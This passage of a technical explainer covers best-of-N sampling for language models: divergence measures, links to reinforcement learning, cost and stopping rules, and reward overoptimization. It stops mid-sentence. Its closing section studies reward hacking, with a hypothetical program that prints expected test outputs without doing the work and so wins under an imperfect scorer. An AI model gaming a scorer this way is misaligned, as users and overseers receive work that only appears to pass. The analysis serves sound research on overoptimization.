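The *bits of selection* are the number of times one would have to halve the proposal to keep only its top 1/N. A procedure that kept exactly the top 1/N would have a KL divergence of log N, which is the same quantity in nats. Best-of-N moves the distribution less than this because it often misses the top 1/N. With N = 16, it returns an output from the top sixteenth 64% of the time, and its KL divergence is 2.65 bits, compared with 4 bits of selection. Bits of selection are convenient because they add across rounds. Taking the best of four best-of-4 winners gives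 the best of 16, and 2 + 2 = 4 bits. KL divergences don't add this way, since best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.64 nats and best-of-16 has one of 1.84 nats.

The *chi-squared divergence* is the average density ratio of the returned outputs, minus 1. It grows like N/2, while the KL divergence grows like log N, because averaging the ratios gives much more weight to the largest ones than averaging their logarithms does. This weighting makes it the better guide to sampling error. If 1,000 responses from the proposal are reweighted by density ratio to estimate a property of best-of-N's output, the estimate is about as precise as one from 1,000/(1 + chi-squared) direct samples, which is 121 for N = 16 and 20 for N = 100. The chi-squared divergence also appears in bounds on the harm from reward errors. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses it in such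 bounds to measure coverage.

The *total variation distance* is the largest change in the probability of any event. Mroueh gives it as N^(−1/(N−1)) − N^(−N/(N−1)). For N = 16, the event that changes most is "the output is in the top 17%", whose probability rises from 17% to 95%. It limits side effects, since the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of responses that contain an apology, can't change by more than the total variation distance.

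The order of the two distributions matters for KL divergence. Averaging over the proposal's outputs instead of the selected ones gives N − 1 − log N, which is 12.2 nats for N = 16. This value is large because selection almost never returns the proposal's low-ranking outputs.

### The relation to the tilted distribution

The *tilted distribution* is the proposal with each output's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1. It maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the proposal, and a smaller β means a stronger tilt. Reinforcement learning for language models commonly uses this objective, so ideal training on it would produce the tilted distribution.

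The size of the shift depends on the reward as well as β, whereas N alone nearly determines it. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) compares rewards that favour outputs the proposal produces often with rewards that favour rare ones. At the same β, the KL divergence is fairly small when the reward favours common outputs and much larger when it favours rare ones.

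For continuous rewards, best-of-N is itself a tilted distribution. Its density ratio to the base distribution is N·u^(N−1), where u = F(r) is the fraction of base samples with reward at most r. This ratio equals N·exp((N − 1)·log u), which is a tilt for the reward log F with β = 1/(N − 1). Best-of-N therefore behaves like ideal reinforcement learning with the logarithm of the rank u as the reward.

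*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that the best-of-N distribution is identical to a tilt for the *original* reward if and only if the reward has a maximum and the shortfall below that maximum follows an exponential distribution. The paper also considers a discrete version with d equally likely outputs and logarithmic rewards. The KL divergence between the two distributions is then about N/(8(N − 2)d²), or 0.000016 nats for N = 10 and d = 100.

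Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which distribution has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. For continuous rewards, the win rate is simply the average rank of the returned outputs. Maximising it under a KL limit is therefore the usual reinforcement learning problem with the rank F as the reward, and the solution is a tilt by exp(c·F) for some constant c. Best-of-N tilts by log F instead, so it is not optimal, but the difference is tiny:

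| N | KL divergence | Win rate of best-of-N | Highest win rate at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.12% | 94.13% |

The two tilts nearly coincide because log u is close to u − 1 when u is close to 1, where most of the selected outputs are. They differ at the bottom of the ranking, but both return those outputs too rarely for this to affect the win rate much. At rank 0.1, best-of-4 makes an output 0.004 times as likely as before, and the optimal tilt with the same KL divergence makes it 0.06 times as likely.

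These figures are for continuous rewards, but Beirami and colleagues found best-of-N very close to the optimum even in a model with only three possible outputs. They also compared it with redrawing until a response passes a fixed score. If a fraction w of draws passes, this method has a KL divergence of log(1/w) and a win rate of 1 − w/2. At 1.84 nats, its win rate is 92.0%, below the 94.1% of best-of-16.

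The result depends on measuring distance by KL divergence. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* shows that if the density ratio is instead capped at M, the highest win rate comes from sampling only from the top 1/M of the proposal. With M = 16, this gives a win rate of 96.9%, clearly better than best-of-16, although neither method makes any output more than 16 times as likely as it was under the proposal.

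The case for best-of-N also depends on caring about win rate. If the size of the rewards matters as well as their order, tilting the distribution by the reward itself can give a much higher mean reward than best-of-N at the same KL divergence. For responses A to E, best-of-16 has a mean reward of 3.96 and a KL divergence of 1.70 nats, and the tilted distribution with the same divergence has a mean reward of 4.03. If E's reward is 50 instead of 5, best-of-16 still returns E only 15% of the time and has a mean reward of 10.6, while the tilted distribution has a mean of about 27. Gui and colleagues accept that win rate is the wrong goal in such cases, but argue that it is a natural one when the reward comes from pairwise choices, which reveal only the order.

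### What happens with long outputs

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, compared best-of-N with the tilted distribution for the original reward. They first proved that a nearly optimal distribution must be close to the optimal one. If a distribution's KL divergence from the proposal is within the limit and its mean reward is lower than the tilted distribution's by g, then its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is at most g/β. For A to E at N = 16, best-of-N's mean reward is lower by 0.07, β is 0.55, and best-of-N's KL divergence from the tilted distribution is 0.13 nats.

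They then considered very long outputs under strong assumptions. The model draws each of m tokens (the short pieces of text it writes one at a time) independently from the same distribution, and the reward is a sum over tokens. They set N = exp(m·δ), so log N is δ nats per token. As m grows, the KL divergence between the best-of-N and tilted distributions, divided by m, goes to zero.

The argument comes from large deviations theory, which studies the probabilities of rare averages. The chance that m tokens will have a particular unusual mix of words is roughly exp(−m·KL), where KL is the divergence of that mix from the model's usual one. Among exp(m·δ) draws, we therefore expect to see the mixes within δ nats of the usual one and almost none beyond. Best-of-N picks the mix with the highest reward among these, and the tilted distribution gives the highest-reward mix within a given KL divergence.

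The two distributions remain different, and selection also makes the tokens dependent on each other. In the paper's example, an output has two tokens, each chosen from the same three options, and the best option has a probability of 20%. After best-of-2, each position holds the best token 33.4% of the time. If the positions were still independent, both would hold it 11.2% of the time, but the actual figure is 7.8%.

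*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, from October 2026, removes the assumption that tokens are independent. It proves the same limit, with the same choice of N, for Markov models, in which the next token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and rewards that are sums over neighbouring contexts. This setting is more realistic and includes rewards such as a penalty for repeating words, but not a score for whether a whole answer is correct, because that score isn't a sum of local parts.

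Both results also need a very large N. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token output requires about 22,000 draws, and a 1,000-token output requires more than 10^43. Best-of-16 on 500-token answers allows less than 0.006 nats per token, so the theorems are better for explaining why the methods are related than as a guarantee for ordinary use.

The numerical evidence is more relevant to small N. Yang and colleagues generated random proposals and rewards, then measured the KL divergence between best-of-N and the tilted distribution for every N up to 1,000. The divergence never exceeded 0.01 nats when there were more than 1,000 possible outputs, and it stayed below 0.5 nats when there were fewer than ten. However, a real reward might be connected with the proposal in ways that these random rewards were not.

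### Why KL divergence is a poor way to compare selection with training

If best-of-N and reinforcement learning have both moved a model by 3 nats, they have not necessarily optimised the reward equally hard, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) warn in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to get a similar change in reward. The divergence of best-of-N grows roughly with log N. For reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes the KL divergence of reinforcement learning methods that change the weights as much higher than that of best-of-N.

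Part of the difference is that training can change things the reward doesn't measure. Suppose a model began 1% of its answers with "Certainly" before training and begins all of them that way afterward. This change alone gives a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats, more than best-of-100 gives, even if the answers are no better. Best-of-N changes the probability of an output only according to its score, so none of its KL divergence comes from changes unrelated to the reward.

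An important change can also produce only a small KL divergence. If training raises the probability of a harmful response from one in a thousand to one in ten and changes nothing else, the divergence is 0.37 nats, which is less than that of best-of-4. Gui and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Some training methods nearly doubled the average response length while achieving a high win rate, and the estimated KL divergence did not reflect large differences in length. KL divergence is also hard to estimate from a limited sample of long texts, and a training procedure that penalises the estimate can exploit its errors.

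Equal KL divergences mean much the same thing for best-of-N and tilting, because both methods reweight the proposal by reward alone. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) fitted one law that predicts performance from the KL divergence and the amount of data used to train the reward model. The law held for both methods and explained 97–99% of the variation. This doesn't contradict the warning, because the result doesn't extend to weight training that also changes the style or length of the model's outputs.

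### What selection and training can reach

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of using a score to improve a system: training the weights, selecting among outputs and rewriting the prompt. In theory, even training usually doesn't make new outputs possible, because a standard language model already gives every permitted string some probability.

Best-of-N can multiply an output's probability by at most N, whereas training can in principle turn a one-in-a-billion output into the usual answer. The change from training also lasts for all later prompts without extra sampling. However, a given training run may not produce that change, even if the network can represent the behaviour.

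The two methods also differ in how much they have to learn. In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Seamus, Raman and colleagues compare training a model on good outputs with training a reward model and using it for best-of-N, on the simple task of generating bit strings. If the models can represent the right answer, direct training does better because its error depends less on the length of the output. If they can't, which method does better depends on how they fall short.

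A larger shift in the distribution doesn't always mean a greater risk of exploiting the scorer. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs that all deserve a score of 0, one of which the scorer rates at 1. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, with the overrated output at 0.15, shifts the distribution by 0.28 nats and reduces the scorer's average error. Raising the overrated output's probability from 0.33 to 0.40 shifts the distribution by only 0.013 nats but increases the error.

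A second example, with five outputs, compares selection with a flexible tilt that stands in for weight training and a restricted tilt that stands in for prompting. When the scorer overrates two rare outputs, selection raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.68 at N = 8, then lowers it towards 0.10 as selection concentrates on the rarest output. The flexible tilt follows a similar path, peaking at 0.67 and falling to 0.40 at the strongest setting tested. The restricted tilt can't concentrate fully on the rare outputs, and ends at 0.60. But when the scorer overrates the most common output, the true reward under the restricted tilt falls to 0.04. The distributions are invented, so the results don't show which real method works best.

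## Counting the cost and deciding when to stop drawing

If the reward is correct, another candidate can never make the returned answer worse, so cost is the only reason to stop drawing. (An imperfect reward adds a second reason, because true quality can start to fall.)

### What one answer costs

Best-of-N requires N generations and N reward evaluations. If a candidate costs g to generate and s to score, one answer costs N(g + s). The table assumes a price of 1 cent to generate each candidate and a scoring price for each of three kinds of oracle.

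| | Reward model | Long test run | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of scoring one candidate | 0.1 cents | 20 cents | $2 |
| Cost of best-of-16 | $0.18 | $3.36 | $32.16 |
| Share spent on scoring | 9% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Best fixed N, if full rank is worth $10 | 29 | 6 | 1 |

A user with a cheap reward model saves money by generating less text, while one with an expensive oracle saves money by scoring fewer candidates. If the oracle always gives identical candidates the same score, the user can score one and reuse the result without changing the selected distribution. Screening candidates with a cheap reward model before an expensive test also saves money, but it changes the selected distribution because the best candidate may fail the screening.

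Memory limits how many candidates a machine can generate at once. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) found that 120 full responses filled an H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. At that rate, generating all the candidates for best-of-3,840 at once takes 32 GPUs. A single GPU can produce 480 responses in four batches of 120, but this takes four times as long as one batch.

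When the candidates run in parallel, the user waits for the slowest one. If generation times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 seconds, the slowest of 16 would take 34 seconds on average, by the same sum as for the light bulbs. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) note in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that large batches are also slow because some responses must queue when the server is full, and because generating many responses together can lengthen the time per token.

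All these costs recur with every prompt, which is why some developers move them into training instead.

### How quickly the gains shrink

For continuous rewards, the best of N candidates has a mean rank of N/(N + 1). One more draw raises this by 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)), which is 0.033 at N = 4, 0.0033 at N = 16 and 0.0001 at N = 100.

The last row of the table assumes that moving from the lowest rank to the highest is worth $10, and that smaller improvements are worth proportionally less. Another draw is then worth buying if $10/((N + 1)(N + 2)) exceeds its price. With human ratings, even a second candidate costs more than it is worth.

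Gain in rank is a suitable measure for users who care about the order of the responses. If the size of the reward matters and the rewards have a heavy tail, the same calculation should use the expected gain in reward, which shrinks more slowly with each additional sample.

Another approach is to keep drawing until a response falls in the top fraction q of the proposal. Each draw succeeds with probability q, so this takes 1/q draws on average, or 20 for the top 5%. The returned response is a random member of the top 5%, with a mean rank of 0.975. Best-of-N needs N = 39 to match that mean rank.

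Drawing until a response lands in the top 5% takes fewer draws than best-of-39 but shifts the distribution further. Every response in the top 5% becomes 20 times as likely and all others become impossible, which gives a KL divergence of 3.00 nats, compared with 2.69 for best-of-39. Although best-of-N has a better win rate at a given KL divergence, Beirami and colleagues point out that drawing to a threshold gives more reward for a given amount of computation.

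### When another batch is worth its cost

Suppose the best candidate so far has rank u and the user is considering m more draws. For any level t above u, the new batch contains a candidate ranked above t with probability 1 − t^m. Integrating this probability from u to 1 gives the expected gain in rank:

∫ᵤ¹ (1 − t^m) dt = 1 − u − (1 − u^(m+1))/(m + 1)

At u = 0.9, the gain is 0.005 for one draw, 0.018 for four and 0.032 for eight. The gain less than doubles from four draws to eight because only the best new candidate counts.

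The user should draw again only if the gain is worth more than the cost. If full rank is worth $10, eight more draws at u = 0.9 are worth 32 cents. The user should therefore continue with the reward model, where those draws cost 9 cents, but stop with the test run, where they cost $1.68.

For a single draw, the gain simplifies to (1 − u)²/2. If c is the cost of a draw as a fraction of the value of full rank, the user should stop once u reaches 1 − √(2c). Looking one draw ahead is enough because u never falls, so a draw that isn't worth its cost now won't be worth it later.

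| | Reward model | Long test run |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at rank | 0.953 | 0.795 |
| Average number of draws | 21 | 4.9 |
| Value minus cost | $9.53 | $7.95 |
| Value minus cost, best fixed N | $9.35 | $7.31 |

Jacobson and colleagues calculate that this rule reaches the mean rank of best-of-N with (N + 1)/2 draws on average, which is 48.75% fewer at N = 40. No rule can reach the same mean rank with fewer draws on average. The saving comes from stopping early in runs that happen to produce a good candidate early. It doesn't depend on some prompts being easier than others, because every prompt has the same distribution of ranks.

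Drawing candidates one at a time is slower than generating them in parallel. Suppose each further round of waiting costs the user 10 cents. In the reward-model case at u = 0.9, a single draw is no longer worthwhile, because it is worth only 5 cents, less than the cost of the wait. A batch of 25 is worth 64 cents and costs 37.5 cents, including the wait, and no other batch size gives a larger net gain.

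Drawing in two batches already saves some of the draws. If the user draws eight candidates, and eight more only if the best ranks below 0.9, the average is 11.4 draws and the mean rank of the selected candidate is 0.936. Best-of-N would need between 14 and 15 draws to match that mean.

The resulting distribution doesn't match best-of-N for any N. Below rank 0.9, the density ratio is the same as for best-of-16, because a response there can be selected only after all sixteen draws. The ratio jumps from 3.3 to 5.5 at rank 0.9 and rises to 11.4 at the top, which is the average number of draws. When rewards are continuous, the ratio at the top equals the average number of draws for every stopping rule. That average is also the most by which such a rule can multiply any response's probability, just as N is for best-of-N.

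### Stopping when the reward distribution is unknown

These calculations assume that the user knows the rank of each candidate, but for a new prompt the user sees only scores. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as a version of the Pandora's Box problem from economics. A person can open any number of boxes, each for a fee c, and keep the best prize found. If all the boxes have the same known prize distribution, the best rule is to stop at the first prize v that reaches a threshold τ, defined by

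E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c

At this threshold, the expected improvement from one more box equals the fee. When the prizes are ranks, τ equals 1 − √(2c), as found above.

The algorithm has to estimate the threshold τ while it draws. After drawing a minimum number of responses, it fits a curve to the upper half of the rewards and calculates a deliberately high estimate of τ, so that uncertainty leads to more drawing. It stops when the highest reward so far reaches this estimate.

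Scores for different prompts can be on very different scales, so the algorithm first converts each reward v to an "acceptance rate", min(1, 2/(1 + exp(κ − v))), where κ is the estimated 99th percentile of rewards for the prompt. The rate is 1 for a response at or above κ, 0.90 for one that is 0.2 below it, and 0.54 for one that is 1 below it. Because of the cap at 1, the algorithm doesn't search for rare responses that are far better than the 99th percentile.

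The method assumes that exp(reward), above the median, follows a shifted exponential distribution, so very high rewards are extremely rare. If they are more common than this, the algorithm can stop too soon. The theoretical guarantee also requires the rewards to come from a known family of distributions, and the paper works it out only for exponential ones. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because we can't tell from a small sample whether one draw in a million would have a far higher reward.

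Kalayci and colleagues tested the algorithm on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. They generated 960 responses for each combination and replayed them in 100 random orders. The algorithm needed 15–35% fewer generations than best-of-N to reach the same average acceptance rate, and the reduction was larger for stricter targets. This comparison excludes the time lost by generating responses one after another.

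### Sharing a budget among prompts

*AdaBoN* avoids most of that delay by using only two batches, and it moves draws between prompts instead of stopping early. In the paper's example, a draw succeeds 95% of the time on one prompt and 5% on the other. With 25 draws each, the expected number of prompts with at least one success is 1.72. If the user instead makes ten draws on each prompt and gives the remaining 30 to whichever prompt has no success yet, the expected number rises to 1.87.

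When rewards are real-valued, the method smooths the first batch of scores for each prompt into an estimated distribution. It then simulates how much each further draw would raise the best reward, and repeatedly gives the next draw to the prompt with the largest expected gain. This greedy procedure would be optimal if the estimates were exact, because the expected gain from each further draw on a prompt never increases.

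The main experiments used groups of five prompts with a budget of 120 draws per prompt. The method used 90 draws on each prompt in the first batch, so it could reallocate only the remaining quarter of the budget among prompts. It achieved a higher total reward than an equal split in a median of 54–62% of comparisons, depending on which of the twelve pairs of language model and reward model was used. It was also competitive with equal splits that had 20% more draws. Its advantage grew with the number of prompts per group, up to 20, the largest number tested.

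The method assumes that smoothing gives a good estimate, which may fail for discrete scores. Because it adds up rewards across prompts, it also favours prompts with widely spread scores, which makes sense only if a point of reward is worth the same on every prompt. The method also needs several prompts at once. With only one, it cannot shift any of the budget to another prompt, so it uses the whole budget in two rounds and takes longer than best-of-N for no benefit.

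The shift now varies by prompt, since a prompt in these groups can get from 90 to 240 draws. By the usual formula, the KL divergence is then roughly 3.5 to 4.5 nats.

### Stopping when waiting has a cost

Jacobson and colleagues propose a rule that handles a single prompt and includes waiting time in the cost. It draws a first batch and uses the time taken to predict how long a second would take, since a busy server usually stays busy for a while. It then chooses the size of the second batch that maximises the expected gain in rank minus the costs of generation and waiting. If no size gives a positive result, it stops. A slow first batch therefore lowers the rank at which the rule stops.

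The rule uses the gain formula above, so it needs the rank of the best candidate. Using a single estimate of this rank would understate the gain. For instance, if the rank is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.0, one more draw gains 0.01 on average, twice the gain of 0.005 at a rank of 0.9. The method therefore predicts a distribution for the rank, using a regression trained on scored responses to other prompts.

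The evaluation simulates 24 configurations, which combine four language models, three reward models and two sets of 100 prompts. Each prompt had 960 scored responses, from which the simulation drew batches of up to 320. It generated waiting times from a random model with a mean of 5 seconds for a batch of 80. The table converts waiting time to a number of generations, adds it to the generations drawn, and gives the reduction in this total compared with best-of-40 at the same mean rank.

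| How waiting time grows with batch size | Cost of one second, in generations | Saving without measured time | Saving with measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any (waiting is free) | 0 | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Not at all | 10 | −0.3% | 0.5% |
| Partly | 10 | −0.5% | 2.6% |
| Partly | 100 | −0.1% | 2.6% |
| In proportion | 10 | 10.3% | 14.0% |
| In proportion | 100 | 9.9% | 28.2% |

Measuring the time helps most when waiting carries a large penalty and the waiting time grows in proportion to batch size. In the middle case, which is probably typical of real servers according to the paper, the saving is under 3%. These settings also favour the method, because waiting times vary a lot and the first batch's time predicts the second's as well as possible. Nobody has tested the rule on a live server.

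When waiting carries no penalty, the same rule would save 25.0% if it had the true ranks, so uncertainty about the rank removes more than half of the possible saving. The paper also notes that, as a side effect, users who arrive when the server is busy may get worse answers.

### Dropping weak candidates early

All the methods so far finish every candidate they start. Speculative rejection, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, abandons most of them partway:

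1. Start far more responses than the GPU could hold at full length.
2. When memory is nearly full, score the unfinished texts and discard a fixed fraction with the lowest scores.
3. Continue the rest, and repeat step 2 whenever memory fills up again.
4. Return the finished response with the highest score.

Stopping low-scoring responses early works to the extent that a response's early score predicts its final one. In one example with 1,000 responses to a single prompt, stopping every response that scored lower at 256 tokens than the eventual winner did at that point would have saved about 85% of the tokens and kept the winner. A user can't know that cutoff in advance, and the reward model was trained on complete responses, so its scores for fragments are less reliable.

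With Llama-3-8B, speculative rejection on one GPU reached rewards that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. It helped less with the instruction-tuned version of the model, whose shorter responses left fewer chances to discard any early. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because speculative rejection ran on purpose-built software while best-of-N used a standard library function.

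The selected distribution depends on how well early scores predict final scores. Suppose the method starts 1,000 responses and finishes 100. If early scores predicted the final order perfectly, the result would be the same as best-of-1,000. If they didn't predict it at all, the 100 finished responses would be a random subset and the result would be the same as best-of-100. The result usually lies between the two, but responses that start badly and end well are less likely to be selected than under best-of-1,000. Since memory determines both the starting number and the timing of the cuts, a different GPU can give a different distribution for the same prompt.

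### Selecting block by block

Block-wise selection applies best-of-N to short pieces of a response. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the model writes K continuations of M tokens each, a scorer picks one, and the model continues from there until the response is complete. The user can start reading after the first block, without waiting for K whole responses.

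The method needs a scorer for unfinished text. Mudgal and colleagues train one to predict the final reward if the unmodified model writes the rest. They report rewards similar to those of best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding* (2025), which scores responses on several goals and looks at the worst result, also found that choosing among four continuations every 16 tokens already beat choosing among 16 whole responses.

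For a 256-token response, drawing four candidates per block means generating 1,024 tokens, compared with 4,096 for best-of-16, but it takes 64 scoring calls instead of 16. This is a good trade with a small scoring model, but a human would have to rate 64 fragments, and a test suite usually can't run on an incomplete program.

Saving tokens this way can also shift the distribution much more. Each block can multiply a response's probability by up to K, so 16 blocks with K = 4 can multiply it by up to 4^16, or about 4.3 billion. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most the average number of blocks times (log K − (K − 1)/K). This bound is 10.2 nats here, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16.

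Block-wise selection and best-of-N over whole responses also favour different responses. Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 6, while another leads to 10 one time in ten and to 5 otherwise. A scorer that perfectly predicts expected reward rates the openings at 6 and 5.5, so block-wise selection picks the first whenever both are available. Best-of-N over whole responses compares final rewards, so with enough draws it returns a response with a reward of 10.

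## Working out what selection does when the reward is imperfect

The stopping rules above all treat a higher-scoring response as better. Suppose instead that the rewards of 1 to 4 for responses A to D match their true quality, but E, which the scorer rates at 5, has a true quality of 0. E might be a program that prints the expected test outputs without doing the work. The selected distribution stays the same because it depends only on the scores, but whenever E is selected, the returned response has a quality of 0 instead of 5.

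| N | Probability of returning E | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 1.96 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 3.12 | 2.92 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 4.63 | 1.46 | 0.35 |

The last column is the win rate against a fresh draw when true quality decides the winner. The mean true quality for any N is

4 × 0.99^N − 0.9^N − 0.7^N − 0.4^N

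The first term gives 4 points to every sample without E. The other terms subtract one point if the sample has nothing better than C, another if it has nothing better than B, and a third if it has only A. These deductions fall almost to zero within a few dozen draws, while 0.99^N takes hundreds of draws to shrink. Quality therefore rises, peaks at 3.25 when N = 12, and then falls. From N = 71 onwards, the selected response is worse on average than an unselected one. If E were a hundred times rarer and D correspondingly more common, quality would peak at nearly 4 when N is about 53, but would still eventually fall towards 0.

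This scorer is excellent by the usual measures. It gives exactly the right score to 99% of the model's responses and ranks 98% of random pairs correctly.

### Random noise in the scores

Not every error does this kind of damage. Suppose the proxy is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both follow normal distributions. A response with a high score then probably has above-average quality and lucky noise. Given the score, the expected quality takes a fixed share of the excess over the average:

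gain in quality = gain in proxy × Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z))

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves this formula and shows that it holds approximately for other noise confined to a narrow range. The paper calls the effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

If quality and noise both have a variance of 1, the proxy has a standard deviation of 1.41. Best-of-100 then gains 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55 points on the proxy, and half of that, 1.77, is a gain in quality. With an exact scorer, best-of-100 would gain 2.51 in quality, and 16 draws would be enough to gain 1.77. If the noise has four times the variance of the quality, best-of-100 gains 5.61 on the proxy but only 1.12 in quality.

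The quality gain is smaller than the proxy gain, but it still grows with N, because the proxy gain grows and the real share of it stays constant. If the noise is independent each time a response is scored, averaging repeated scores also improves the scorer. When quality and noise have equal variances, averaging four scores per response raises the real share from 50% to 80% and the gain from best-of-100 to 2.24. Averaging doesn't correct for E, which the scorer overrates every time.

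The noisy scorer with equal variances misorders a quarter of all pairs, compared with 2% for the scorer that overrates E. Yet the noisy scorer's best-of-100 responses are truly better than a fresh draw about 92% of the time, compared with 35% for the other scorer's, because selection depends on the errors among the highest scores.

Since noise of this kind can't make quality fall, the declines that Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw with real reward models need another explanation. They attribute them mostly to what they call extremal Goodhart, in which a reward model learns a pattern that holds for ordinary responses but fails for extreme ones. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, and selection then pushes length past the point where it improves the answer.

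### Rare errors and heavy tails

Even scoring errors unrelated to quality can make the selected response's true quality fall as N grows, if they are rare and large. The next table gives the mean true quality of the selected response, in standard deviations above the unselected mean, when quality is normally distributed. In the last two rows, the scorer is exact except for 1% of responses, chosen regardless of their quality.

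| Scorer | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Normal noise with the same variance as quality | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| Adds 10 points to 1% of responses | 0.99 | 1.51 | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| Adds huge, widely varying amounts to 1% of responses | 0.99 | 1.50 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

With 100 draws, the sample usually contains one or two overrated responses, and one of them wins whatever its quality. With 1,000 draws, it contains about ten. If all ten are overrated by the same 10 points, the best of them wins, so the result is roughly a best-of-10 and the winner's quality rises again. If the extra points vary widely, the most overrated response wins, and it is no better than a random response.

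Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both outcomes in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy as quality plus an independent error and study how the mean quality of responses that score above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the mean quality returns to that of an unselected response, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the error has a light enough tail, such as a normal one, and quality has no upper limit, the mean quality grows without bound.

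How strongly selection favors better responses depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose a response needs an error of 100 to pass the threshold, and a response one point better needs 99. If errors follow a Pareto distribution with index 2, the better response is only 2% more likely to pass, so passing is almost no evidence of quality. If errors are instead normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the two responses need errors of 10 and 9, the better response is about 15,000 times as likely to pass.

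The error must be subexponential, meaning that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely as a single error to exceed any very high value. A huge total then nearly always comes from one extreme error rather than two moderately large ones. Pareto and lognormal errors meet this condition. The tail of the quality distribution must also be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. Otherwise, an exceptional score might well come from exceptional quality.

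These theorems are about thresholds, but they also apply to best-of-N. Once we know the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from all the responses that score higher. Best-of-N therefore selects responses above a threshold equal to the runner-up's score, which rises as N grows.

Heavy tails also make the KL divergence a poor safeguard, which is the main subject of the paper. Suppose errors follow the same Pareto distribution, and training raises the probability of an error above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred. The mean error rises from 2 to about 22, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. Training could produce the same increase with a KL divergence of 0.001 nats by raising the probability of errors above 100,000 from one in ten billion to one in ten thousand. Best-of-N has some protection against this because it cannot multiply any probability by more than N.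 Multiplying a probability by 10,000 takes at least 10,000 draws, for which the usual formula gives a KL divergence of more than 8 nats.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they tested. With light-tailed, independent errors, quality should keep growing as selection increases, so they suspect the declines seen in practice come from errors that depend on quality. E is an example, since the highest-scoring response is also the worst. Independent errors can at worst return quality to the unselected average, but errors that depend on quality can push it lower.

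The dependence can be subtle. In one of their examples, the scorer is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the mean, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the ones in between. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. But to score 10, an excellent response needs a quality of 10, while a middling one needs noise of about 10, which is only five of its standard deviations. At high scores the middling responses therefore win, and quality levels off instead of growing. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but it should be 1, because among the middling responses the best ones need the least luck.)

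### Correct and incorrect answers competing for the top score

For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano and colleagues use a simpler model than the split into quality and error. Each draw is correct with probability p, and scores follow one distribution for correct answers and another for incorrect ones. A sample of N contains about Np correct answers, and best-of-N succeeds if one of them scores higher than every incorrect answer.

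When N is large, the effect of selection depends on whether correct or incorrect answers are more common among the very highest scores. A heavy upper tail in the scores is therefore not harmful in itself, because the high scores may belong to correct answers.

At small N, a different property decides. Going from one draw to two changes the outcome only if one answer is correct and the other isn't, so accuracy rises if a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. Combining the early trend with the eventual one gives four phases:

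| From N = 1 to N = 2 | As N grows without limit | Typical course of accuracy | If scores are normal, correct answers have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Tends to 1 | Improves throughout | A higher mean and a larger spread |
| Falls | Tends to 1 | Falls, then recovers | A lower mean and a larger spread |
| Rises | Tends to 0 | Improves, then falls | A higher mean and a smaller spread |
| Falls | Tends to 0 | Falls throughout | A lower mean and a smaller spread |

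If the spreads are equal, selection favors the group with the higher mean in the long run as well. If the means are also equal, it favors neither group.

The most misleading case is when accuracy rises and then falls as N grows, because a trial with a small N makes the scorer look good. This happens when the scorer gives correct answers higher scores on average, but its scores for incorrect answers vary more. Yano and colleagues often found this pattern in the real reward-model scores they examined.

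They also estimate when the incorrect answers catch up. Setting the highest correct and incorrect scores equal, with the √(2 ln N) approximation for normal maxima, gives

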